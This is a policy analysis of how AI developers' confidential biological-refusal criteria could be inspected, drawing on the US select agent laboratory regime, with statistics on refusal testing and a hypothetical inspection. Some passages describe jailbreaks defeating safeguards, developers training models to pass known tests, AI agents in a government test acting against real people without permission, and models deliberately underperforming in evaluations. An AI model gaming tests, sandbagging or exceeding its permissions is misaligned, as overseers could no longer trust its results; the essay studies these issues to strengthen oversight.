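In *Catching bugs*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) examined the program as a model for regulating AI. They thought it was a good precedent for licensing because, unusually, it covers research as well as finished products. They also thought it had made the country safer, since it had suspended or revoked 10 registrations when there were only about 300 entities. The evidence for this is modest, because nobody knows how many accidents those decisions prevented, and the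 three experts they interviewed had all worked for CDC.

The table compares the two regimes in the United States as of October 2026:

| Element | Laboratories with select agents | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A certificate, valid for at most three years | None |
| Public standard | Detailed federal regulations and a list of agents | Broad risk levels that each developer defines for itself |
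| Confidential plan | A security plan that must meet the regulations | Safeguard criteria that must meet the developer's own policy |
| Right of entry | Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy records | None; outsiders come by agreement |
| Vetted inspectors | Federal staff, nearly all with advanced degrees | Government institutes and private testers, with no common qualification |
| Incident reporting | Immediate, for every theft, loss or release | New York will require reports of serious incidents from January 2027 |
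| Power to stop work | Officials can stop one project or suspend the whole entity | Normally the developer decides |
| Aggregate publication | National totals every year | Each developer's own reports |
| Review of the inspectors | GAO, inspectors general and internal reviews | No regular review |

Existing law would not fill many of these gaps. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock et al. (2024) looked for federal powers that officials could already use on the most capable AI models, and ranked the program's powers among the less promising, behind export controls and the Defense Production Act. But they were asking whether existing law could apply to AI, and Congress could still copy the program's design in a new law.

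The idea of a registered entity suits AI particularly well. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers as organisations, rather than specific models or uses. Anthropic's missing classifiers show why this matters. The fault was in how the company handled its contractors' traffic, so someone who tested only the model would probably have missed it.

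### When the secret document contains the standard

A laboratory inspector checks a secret plan against a public regulation, and checks what the staff do against the plan. If the plan allows unlocked freezers, the inspector can reject it, because the regulation requires laboratories to secure their freezers. An AI developer's public policy is much less specific. The developer may promise to block help with biological weapons, but it defines which questions count as help in its own confidential criteria, whereas laboratories work from a public list of select agents that they did not write.

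Suppose a developer's criteria allow any answer that only repeats published information, and the model follows this rule in 498 of an inspector's 500 test requests. The inspector can report that the safeguard works almost perfectly, but the tests measure only whether the model follows the rule, not whether the rule is right. A virologist might think the rule is wrong, because a novice's main difficulty may be finding the right published information and applying it to a failed experiment.

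Auditing AI safeguards differs from inspecting laboratories in degree. Laboratory regulations are vague in places, and *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, a guide from a group of high-containment laboratories, notes that there are several possible ways to comply, so inspectors also use their own judgement. But inspectors and laboratories agree that the aim is to keep listed organisms away from people without approval, whereas specialists can disagree about whether a particular AI answer on virology is dangerous at all.

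One small part of the program decides whether particular experiments are too dangerous. Laboratories need special permission for a few kinds of experiment, including some that would make a select agent resistant to drugs. From 2014 to 2021, CDC received 113 requests about experiments that might need this permission, according to figures that Anderson-Samways and Acharya quote. It decided that 20 did, and refused eight because they could have made a human disease harder to control.

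This is a useful precedent because the categories are public and the government applies them, which shows that a government can publish at least some rules about dangerous biology. But CDC received only about 14 requests a year, each from an identified laboratory, and officials could ask questions before answering. An AI developer's classifier has to judge a huge number of messages, usually within seconds, from people the developer knows little about.

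Listing known dangers is also much easier than writing a rule for new ones. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council considered whether the program could replace its list by predicting how dangerous an organism would be from its genetic sequence. The committee concluded that scientists could not make such predictions reliably enough for regulation, and might not be able to for decades or even a century. Safeguard criteria face a similar problem when a user asks about an organism or a method that nobody has assessed.

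Anderson-Samways and Acharya would therefore combine a checklist for known dangers with case-by-case assessment of less certain ones. They point to Canada, which requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with pathogens in general and has stricter rules for a short list of the most dangerous. A regulator could similarly write fixed rules for requests that nearly all specialists would refuse, and ask developers to justify how they handle the rest.

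Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that government examiners check both whether a developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework is adequate. Examiners should assess adequacy, but they would still need something to measure it against.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests judging a company against its own policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the best practice in the industry. For biological refusals, the company's policies refer back to the document under inspection, and there are hardly any regulations. Best practice is more promising, because an inspector who had read several developers' criteria could ask why one company blocks a kind of request that another allows, which no outsider can do now. But the comparison would not reveal a mistake that all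 the companies had made.

A developer that knows exactly how inspectors will test its model can train the model to pass. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend keeping checklists for AI private and changing them often. Private checklists would remove one of the best features of the laboratory regime, which is that anyone can read the standard and argue with it. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the standard and keeping the specific tests secret, much as schools publish the syllabus but not the exam questions.

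### Vials and answers

The National Academies found that the select agent rules are most effective at controlling who holds and transfers known stocks. The rules provide a "chain of custody" in which registered senders pass named agents to registered recipients.

Laboratories reported 88 losses from 2004 to 2010, a period with 3,412 transfers, according to *Pathogen Security*, a review by a CDC scientist (Morse, 2015). Investigators confirmed only one of the losses, a fungus that went missing in the post, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it. These figures don't rule out a theft, but officials at least had named agents and recorded shipments to check.

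Nobody can count a harmful explanation in the same way. A user can copy it, send it to others and delete the conversation, and the developer can't get it back. If nobody acts on it for years, there may be no event to prompt an investigation. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts or companies' models, so that no single developer had a record of the whole plan.

AI developers can record everything a user asks and everything the model answers, while laboratories have no comparable record of what their scientists do with their hands. An inspector could use these logs to look, months later, for dangerous conversations that the safeguards missed. However, the logs are useful only if the developer keeps them and someone recognises those conversations among millions of ordinary ones, and they don't show what the user did next.

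The program does not regulate information. The genetic material it covers is a physical substance that a laboratory can lock in a freezer. Its rules also leave out shorter sequences that could be dangerous, according to the legal analysis *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

Both regimes block only some of the routes to a weapon. In *Microbial threat lists*, Casadevall and Relman (2010) pointed out that many select agents occur in nature, where someone with training in microbiology could find them. They thought the restrictions made most sense for organisms such as smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. Similarly, strict criteria at one AI developer are less useful if a textbook or a competitor's model gives the same help. Those criteria also can't control a capable model that the developer has released for anyone to download, because users can run it without the developer's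 classifiers.

### Findings that expire

A laboratory's certificate can last three years because buildings change slowly and the laboratory must get approval before it adds a room or an agent. An AI developer can retrain a classifier or change the score that triggers a block in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. The program typically takes weeks to issue an inspection report, and a report on a classifier that took as long could be out of date when it arrived.

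It would be more sensible to let developers make urgent changes to their safeguards at once and report them afterwards than to require approval for every change. A developer that discovers a way around its safeguards should fix the problem the same day, because waiting for an inspector would leave the model exposed.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, an inspector might find that a classifier works on a certain model at a certain blocking score. That finding would lapse if the developer released a new model or raised the score. They also propose thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

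The laboratory program has weaker versions of some of this, such as amendment assessments and compliance inspections. It lacks automated monitoring, which may be the most important part for AI.

### Few companies to inspect

The program must cover 230 entities across the country, whereas only a few companies develop the most capable AI models. Inspectors could visit each company every month, or work there permanently as they do at American nuclear power plants. A developer would find it much harder to prepare for a permanent inspector than for a visiting one.

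An inspector who works with the same few people every day may start to see things as they do, or hope for a job with them. This increases the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and its auditor. This would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would also make it harder to recruit from a small pool of specialists.

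Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect a government to have more trouble hiring AI experts than biologists, partly because AI companies pay so much. The problem may be less severe for biological safeguards, because deciding whether an answer is dangerous takes a microbiologist as well as someone who understands classifiers, and the government already employs microbiologists. But their skills can fade, and a former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that people who join CDC "lose the hands-on component" of research.

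Anonymity is also harder to preserve in a small industry. The program can publish the number of serious findings without revealing which of 230 entities they concern. If there were only five developers, a report that one of them had a serious fault would lead people to guess which one, and a leak about one inspection might be enough to identify it. The inspectors would have to name the companies, publish less, or wait until the fault was fixed before reporting it.

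AI inspectors might also hesitate to use their power to stop work. Suspending a laboratory affects its staff and their research, whereas switching off a popular model could affect millions of people with no interest in biology. A partial halt, like those the program can impose on laboratories, would be milder. For example, an inspector could order a developer to block a certain class of biological questions until it had repaired the safeguard.

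### Public inspectors or private auditors?

Most authors who propose outside checks on AI agree that the checkers need confidential information. They disagree about whether the checkers should work for the government.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing regimes, mostly American. They include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, medical software and company accounts, but not biological laboratories. The paper divides each audit into three steps: designing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence under government oversight.

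Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risk was uncertain, the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, and a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues concluded that governments should carry out the most safety-critical tests of AI models themselves, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check management and security, and test models from the outside, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this.

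Confidential biological criteria meet nearly all of those conditions, so the argument favours public inspectors. But Stein and colleagues studied how governments divide the work and did not measure which division works best. Governments may have kept doing what they did before. Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. A crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually examine the wreckage, so regulators find out when their standards were wrong.

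Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with secure access to confidential material, because they don't want to depend entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. GAO's finding that the laboratory program's inspectors were overworked and often late lends some support to this view. Companies already show their accounts to private auditors, who publish conclusions that investors rely on.

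A company can reward an auditor who is easy to please. Brundage and colleagues accept this objection and suggest remedies. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a new body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve that body's standards. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, so they may gain from the arrangement, but they know the practical difficulties better than most.

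Their proposal also shows how far voluntary checks are from the laboratory regime. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and that the top two are not yet feasible. Legal powers would help close part of this gap, because a government inspector could demand original records, and a company that falsified them could face prosecution.

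The two camps overlap, since Stein and colleagues leave much of the work to private firms, and Brundage and colleagues want government approval of standards. ARI would have government examiners inspect every large developer from the start and might add accredited private verifiers later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. Anderson-Samways and Acharya similarly favour federal inspectors with regular outside advice. They cite Great Britain, where expert committees advise laboratory inspectors on unfamiliar pathogens and techniques.

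Other arrangements would need less new law. RAND, a research organisation, describes four ways to make AI developers comply with security standards. They range from a government-enforced regime for high-risk developers to self-regulation with more government help. Between these, an industry group could certify companies, or the government could authorise developers before federal agencies use their models. Government authorisation would give officials leverage without a licensing requirement, but only over companies that want federal business.

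### What the select agent rules have cost research

The 1996 law on select agents required officials to keep the agents available for legitimate research and education. But the program's inspectors check safety and security, and do not measure whether the rules obstruct useful work. Others have tried to estimate how much the rules obstruct it.

The best-known attempt is by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola virus before and after the laws changed, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that is not a select agent. The number of papers on the two select agents rose after 2002, and more organisations took part. But funding rose much faster, so each million dollars produced fewer papers. The last column in this table follows from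 the other two:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even for the unregulated bacterium. If the same general increase affected all three, the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 3.7 times more than it otherwise would have, and the cost of an Ebola paper about 1.5 times more.

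The Scientist headlined its report on the study *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, which claims more than these figures show. Morse points out that the study did not account for differences in the kind of research done in each period, or for the high cost of animal experiments in secure laboratories. He had helped design the original rules, so he had some reason to defend them, but his objection is sound. The sudden, large increase in funding after the anthrax letters may also have paid for buildings and long projects that took years to produce papers. The rules probably account for some of the extra cost, but nobody can say how much.

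Dias and colleagues also found that new scientists entered the field after 2002, but many did not stay. International collaboration declined for some anthrax research and grew for Ebola. Most of the researchers they interviewed thought collaboration had increased, although transfer restrictions slowed it, and nearly all complained about the paperwork.

Surveys suggest that researchers dislike the burden of the rules more than regulation itself. In a 2004–2005 survey, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations, according to Morse. In a later survey, 93% agreed that the government should regulate select agents.

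*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the expense of security and staff vetting contributed to some institutions' decisions to stop select agent work. Its findings came from interviews with researchers, safety staff, companies and public health laboratories. Many of the institutions that continued had limited the number of people with access or cut back their programmes for visiting scientists. The study was too small to show how common these responses were, and it found little or no data on later consequences, such as lost expertise.

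Casadevall and Relman argued that these effects could leave the country more vulnerable to an attack or an epidemic, because fewer scientists would know how to respond. According to *Trimming tiers* (2025), a Georgetown University study, listing an organism makes it harder to study, which can slow the development of vaccines and treatments that might justify removing it from the list. The study also found no established way to evaluate whether the rules reduce the risk, and no clear public criteria for removing an agent, although it praised recent improvements. Officials do sometimes remove agents, as they did with *Brucella*.

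AI safeguards could have a similar effect on vaccine researchers whose legitimate questions look dangerous. A scientist who is refused can try another model or apply for vetted access, which is easier than building a secure laboratory, but many may give up. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper on specialised AI for biology, argues that restrictions should be proportionate because these tools could help with vaccines, crops and new medicines.

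Inspectors could unintentionally encourage developers to block legitimate research. The public might blame inspectors if safeguards missed a dangerous request that led to an attack, but hardly anyone would blame them if a treatment arrived a year late because a model had refused to help. If inspectors counted only missed requests, a developer could pass by blocking every question about viruses.

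## What could an inspector of AI criteria test, and how much would the result prove?

An inspector of safeguard criteria would have to check whether the rules are good enough, whether the company's systems apply them, whether those systems can handle requests they weren't prepared for, and whether the company records and corrects its exceptions, incidents and changes. A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Anthropic's rules may have been sensible during the months when its biological classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic.

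| Test | Evidence | Access | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the criteria adequate? | The full criteria, the threat scenarios behind them and an agreed standard | The documents and the people who wrote them | A reading room at the company; vetted specialists; no copies leave |
| Does the deployed system match them? | Live settings and version histories for every product | Read-only accounts on the company's systems | Accounts that open only these settings and log everything the inspector views |
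| Does it work on unseen cases? | Answers to new dangerous and legitimate requests | Ordinary accounts, plus a test copy with safeguards that the inspector can switch off | A sealed test system that hides the requests from the company and keeps the answers inside |
| Are exceptions, incidents and changes recorded and corrected? | Approvals, incident reports, change logs and samples of conversations | Records that the inspector chooses; private interviews | Users' names removed; records stay on the company's computers |

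The following example of how an inspection might work uses a hypothetical company and hypothetical results. The company offers its model to the public through an app, to businesses through a cloud partner, and, with looser safeguards, to vetted biologists. Federal inspectors visit under a law that does not exist yet.

### Are the criteria adequate?

This test needs a standard from outside the company, and nobody has agreed on one. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no accepted way to judge whether biological safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that lets them work as agents. Refusal rates varied so much between companies that the study concluded there is no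 consensus on how much useful research to give up for safety.

A regulator could start from BioTIER, the set of requests that SecureBio used to test Astra. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how 15 specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 requests and approved each one by consensus after three rounds of review. They sorted the requests into three sets:

- 249 concern the narrow group of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. A model should refuse these to general users, and even biosecurity experts would need extra vetting to get answers.
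- 149 concern dual-use research. A model should refuse these to the public but may answer verified researchers.
- 144 concern ordinary biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects. A model should always answer these.

Requests about select agents carry a tag, so a regulator could link that part of the standard to the existing federal list. The sets also make disagreements more specific. A company and an inspector who would argue at length about what counts as "help with a weapon" might agree fairly quickly on which set a topic belongs in.

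But the categories come from a single organisation, which also works for AI developers, so a regulator would need to consult other specialists before adopting them. SecureBio offers BioTIER to developers for testing before release, which makes it more suitable as a shared standard than as a secret exam. Other efforts are at an early stage. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has started a working group with Concordia AI that includes experts from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States, but the group focuses on measuring what models can do rather than deciding what they should refuse.

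The inspector also needs criteria precise enough that a developer can fail them. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to turn policy statements into requirements for the safeguards. A policy that forbids users from doing something becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing it, along with a description of the attackers the developer has in mind.

Some outsiders have already seen the kind of material this test requires. OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. The institute also had access to OpenAI's internal safety monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. UK AISI used this material to look for ways around the safeguards, but a biologist could use the same policy guidance to judge the rules.

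In the invented inspection, three biologists spend four days in the company's reading room, comparing its criteria with a standard that has 60 categories. The criteria match in 57. In two others the company is stricter, with a good reason for one of them. In the last category, it lets the model give any information that has already appeared in a scientific paper, even on the most dangerous topics. The company argues that an attacker could read the papers anyway, but the biologists disagree and record a finding.

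Because that finding is a judgement, the inspectors should write down their reasons and let the company respond before the report is final.

### Does the deployed system match the criteria?

A company may run the same model with different filters in different products. Brundage and colleagues warn about "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-protected flagship product and overlooks a riskier one. GovAI recommends reporting separately on the safeguards for each major way a company offers a model.

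The inspectors should start with a complete list of products and compare each one's live settings with the approved criteria. They should also send some test requests from ordinary accounts opened without telling the company. Otherwise they might inspect a specially prepared system. Brundage and colleagues also suggest developing a statistical signature of the model that auditors tested and using it to confirm that customers have the same model.

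At the invented company, the app and the biologists' version match the criteria. The cloud partner's version still has a classifier from four months earlier, because an update failed and nobody noticed. The inspectors treat this as serious and tell the company the same day. The company installs the right classifier that evening, and the inspectors check it again in the morning.

### What 300 requests can prove

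To test performance, the inspectors need requests that the company has never seen. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to a model, information about it and time to study it. Testing refusals requires relatively little access to the model. The inspectors can mostly send requests and read the answers, without examining the model's internal workings. If they could also switch off one safeguard at a time, they could see which one had blocked a request.

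Enough time for testing may be harder to get. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, though inspectors with legal powers could set their own timetable.

Before the test, the inspectors write down what will count as a miss or a false block, so they can't adjust the definitions to suit the results. They then send 300 dangerous requests and 400 legitimate ones to the corrected system. It blocks all 300 dangerous requests and 12 of the legitimate ones.

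A perfect score on the dangerous requests does not mean that the system never misses. A system that missed one such request in 1,000 would still pass this test about three times out of four. The useful question is how high the miss rate could be before a perfect score became surprising. If the system missed 1% of requests like these, its chance of blocking 300 in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A perfect score would then happen only about one time in 20, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 1%. When a test finds no misses, dividing three by the number of requests gives roughly this bound. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the inspectors would need about 3,000 requests.

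The result is weaker evidence about any single type of danger. If the 300 requests covered ten types, with 30 of each, the upper bound for any one type would be about 10%. A system could have a weakness on one type and still produce this overall result.

The 12 false blocks are 3% of the 400 legitimate requests. A different 400 would probably give a slightly different figure, and the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) is about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the agreed standard allowed up to 5%, the company would probably have met it, but the inspectors could not be sure.

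The result also depends on who labels the requests. Suppose a second biologist thinks three of the 12 blocked requests were too risky to answer. Removing them from the sample leaves nine false blocks in 397, or about 2.3%. The inspectors should publish both figures, because the difference shows how much the disagreement affects the result.

### Why an attacker can do better than the sample

The 1% bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that capability test results likewise support statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but that it is unclear how well they carry over to a different context.

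A determined attacker revises requests that fail, so his attempts are not a random sample. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can keep using it. The safeguards will then miss close to 100% of his requests, even though the inspectors' calculation was correct.

UK AISI found that the safeguards of every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In February 2026, AISI described an automated way to find jailbreaks that work on many requests, even against the best-defended systems.

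The sample may also be too simple. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, models failed to detect many dangers hidden in biological data rather than in the wording of a request. The paper also describes harm from a single message as unlikely. Inspectors should therefore include long conversations and requests with data attached. They should count each conversation as one case, because ten messages from one conversation provide much less evidence than ten separate conversations.

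They also need a test in which people adapt their attacks. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* outlines how a developer could measure the effort that skilled testers need to get past its safeguards. The developer then puts the result into a model that estimates how many real attackers the extra effort would discourage. After release, the developer keeps watching for new attack methods, for instance through a jailbreak bounty, and responds if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

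In the hypothetical inspection, two testers spend two weeks trying to defeat the safeguards and succeed after 61 hours. The company fixes the weakness. This result does not conflict with the perfect score on the 300 requests, because the two tests measure different things. It is also harder to interpret, because someone less skilled might need a year and someone who buys the method from another attacker might need five minutes.

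### Are exceptions, incidents and changes recorded?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that developers log requests, answers and any tools the AI uses, and that they be able to report incidents quickly and withdraw a dangerous model. Inspectors could check all of these, but they should choose the records themselves. If the company chooses which 20 approved users' files to show, those files will probably be in order.

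Checking in both directions is best. The inspectors start from the live list of users with looser safeguards and ask for the file that justifies each approval. They then start from the approved files and check that each user has only the access the file allows. In the invented company, 38 of 40 sampled users have complete files, while the other two have left the university that vouched for them. The inspectors also compare engineers' records of system failures with the official incident log. They find that a classifier failed for six hours in March, and that the company restored it without reviewing the conversations it had missed.

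A company might have a good reason to withhold a record, but Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, when it refuses access without adequate justification.

Interviews can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but a company can limit whom inspectors talk to. In November 2026, OpenAI announced embedded assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see some of the same internal material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack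 messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

These assessments test whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, not whether they refuse biological requests, but the same restrictions would weaken a biological inspection. For example, the engineer who knows about the six-hour failure might not be on the approved list.

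Employees also need to know that they won't be fired for talking to an inspector. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A law could forbid retaliation and specify in advance what staff may tell an inspector.

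### Keeping the material secret

The company needs to keep its criteria secret, and the inspectors need to keep their test requests secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to pass.

Companies considering a merger share sensitive records through a "clean room", where a small team can study the material. They keep that team out of business decisions in which the information would give them an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest clean rooms for AI audits, along with secure devices that the company monitors. Charnock and colleagues add staff screening, escorts, and temporary accounts that give each person access only to what they need and expire automatically.

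For biological criteria, the biologists could read the rules without seeing any source code, and the engineers could check the settings without reading the threat scenarios. The lead inspector would need to see enough of both to notice if the settings didn't match the rules. Inspectors' notes would stay in the room until a security officer cleared them. The officer should work for the regulator, because a company employee might remove criticism as well as secrets.

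Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on the test requests without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also add distinctive text to the requests, which might later help them detect whether a model had trained on them. Secure computing systems might eventually enforce such promises. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried one that protects both the company and the auditor, but only with small AI models that were not in public use.

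A public inspector needs a rule for what can be removed from its published report, and it could adopt the one in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing text affects its conclusions, as Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The inspector should not accept another term of the agreement, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

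### Testing the inspectors

The inspectors in the invented case found five problems: the exemption for published papers, the old classifier, the 61-hour jailbreak, the two outdated approvals and the failure in March. This list doesn't show how many others they missed.

Planting faults would give some idea of how well inspectors find them. An outside office, such as an inspector general's, could arrange this with one or two people at the company, using a copy of the system that serves no real customers. They might switch off a classifier in one product, restore an old version of a rule and remove an approval from the files, without telling the inspectors what to look for.

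If the inspectors found eight of ten planted faults, their detection rate would be 80%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval would run from 49% to 94%. Finding 32 of 40 over several inspections would narrow the interval to about 65–90%. As in a laboratory, the rate would apply only to faults like the planted ones. UK AISI has used a related exercise, called an auditing game, to compare ten ways of detecting AI models that deliberately underperform in tests.

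A second team could repeat the inspection with its own specialists and new requests, without seeing the first team's notes. The overlap between their findings would allow a rough estimate of what both had missed, as it would for laboratories. Comparing the two teams' results would also show how much they depend on the people involved. If the second team defeated the safeguards in nine hours, the first team's figure of 61 hours should carry little weight. If two groups of biologists read the same criteria and disagreed about a quarter of the categories, the standard would need more work before anyone used it to penalise a company.

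### Who should inspect?

The choice is between a new federal inspectorate, a government institute like CAISI or UK AISI, and private auditors with a licence.

| | Federal inspectorate | Government institute | Licensed private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Could enter, copy records and order corrections if Congress passed a law | Depends on the company's agreement | Depends on a contract or an audit law; could refuse to certify a company but not order it to change |
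| Expertise | Could use secret intelligence; would have to recruit AI specialists | Has AI testers and can use secret intelligence; often needs outside biologists | Can assemble specialists quickly; may lack secret intelligence |
| Pay | Government salaries, which AI companies can easily beat | The same difficulty | Can pay more, but someone has to fund it |
| Conflicts | Political pressure; hopes of a job in the industry | The same, plus a need to stay on good terms with companies | Income from the companies they judge |

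The institutes have the most experience, but they can lose access. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release but gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Mythos 5.1 has looser biological safeguards than Fable 5.1, so an inspector would particularly want to see it.

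Governments have knowledge that private auditors lack, though private groups already do much of the biological testing. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* therefore overstates the limits on biological testing when it argues that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the tests require very sensitive information. But judging which attackers the criteria should stop may well depend on secret intelligence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits governments with particular expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out how attackers might behave.

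Public agencies can buy the expertise they lack. The European Commission's AI Office chose a group of organisations including SecureBio to develop tests of biological threats, and CAISI had already given SecureBio a contract, according to SecureBio (2026). Contracting helps with recruitment but brings back the conflict of interest if the same specialists also work for the developers.

The risk of a financial conflict of interest is most obvious for private auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues think this limit might be impractical in AI because there are so few clients.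 They want the industry to move away from having companies pay their own auditors. One way would be to charge developers a fee and let a regulator choose and pay the auditor.

One body need not run all four tests. Checking live settings and records depends on legal power, so it suits federal inspectors. Judging the criteria and attacking the safeguards depend more on rare skills, so the inspectors could hire outside specialists for these tests, under strict rules about the specialists' other clients. The inspectors would still need to know enough to tell when a specialist was wrong.

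### Objections to inspecting AI criteria

Every additional reader could leak the criteria. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter by attacksurfaceai, reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access given to a contractor. Government testers make mistakes too. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. On 1 October it described changes to how it secures its tests and said that work remained.

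These cases are good reasons to give inspectors access only to what they need. They can read the criteria in a locked room without a copy of the model or an internet connection. A leak of the criteria would be easier to repair than a leak of the model, since the company could change its rules and retrain its classifier. But it could not make people forget its threat scenarios, so very few inspectors should see those.

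Results would also go out of date. Letting findings lapse when the system changes solves only part of this, because someone must decide which changes matter, and according to Brundage and colleagues there is no consensus on that yet. Repeating the full test after every significant change would use up requests quickly. Testing a company that made 20 such changes a year would require 14,000 new requests, whereas BioTIER's 542 took 15 specialists and several rounds of review. The inspectors could instead run a smaller secret set automatically after each change and save the full test for major releases.

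A fixed procedure can turn into box-ticking, a complaint laboratories made about the counting of vials. A company could prepare perfect files and train its model on whatever inspectors usually ask. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to choose their methods and to widen an inspection when they notice something unexpected. A regulator could make inspections harder to rehearse by reserving, say, a quarter of each visit for questions that are not on the checklist, although inspections would then be harder to compare.

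Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a limited audit over a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year. These audits would cover many kinds of risk, so a biological inspection alone might cost less. Even at $1 million each, annual inspections of five developers would cost $5 million a year. A small company with a specialised biological model would find an inspection much harder to afford. The company's staff, including some who maintain the safeguards, would also have to answer questions and set up secure access.

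False assurance is the hardest problem to solve. A confidential inspection could be as hard for outsiders to judge as the companies' own unpublished tests, which Epoch AI criticised. A government seal of approval might even increase false assurance, because people would trust it more than a company's own claims. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, UK AISI does not intend its tests to certify a system as safe or unsafe, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

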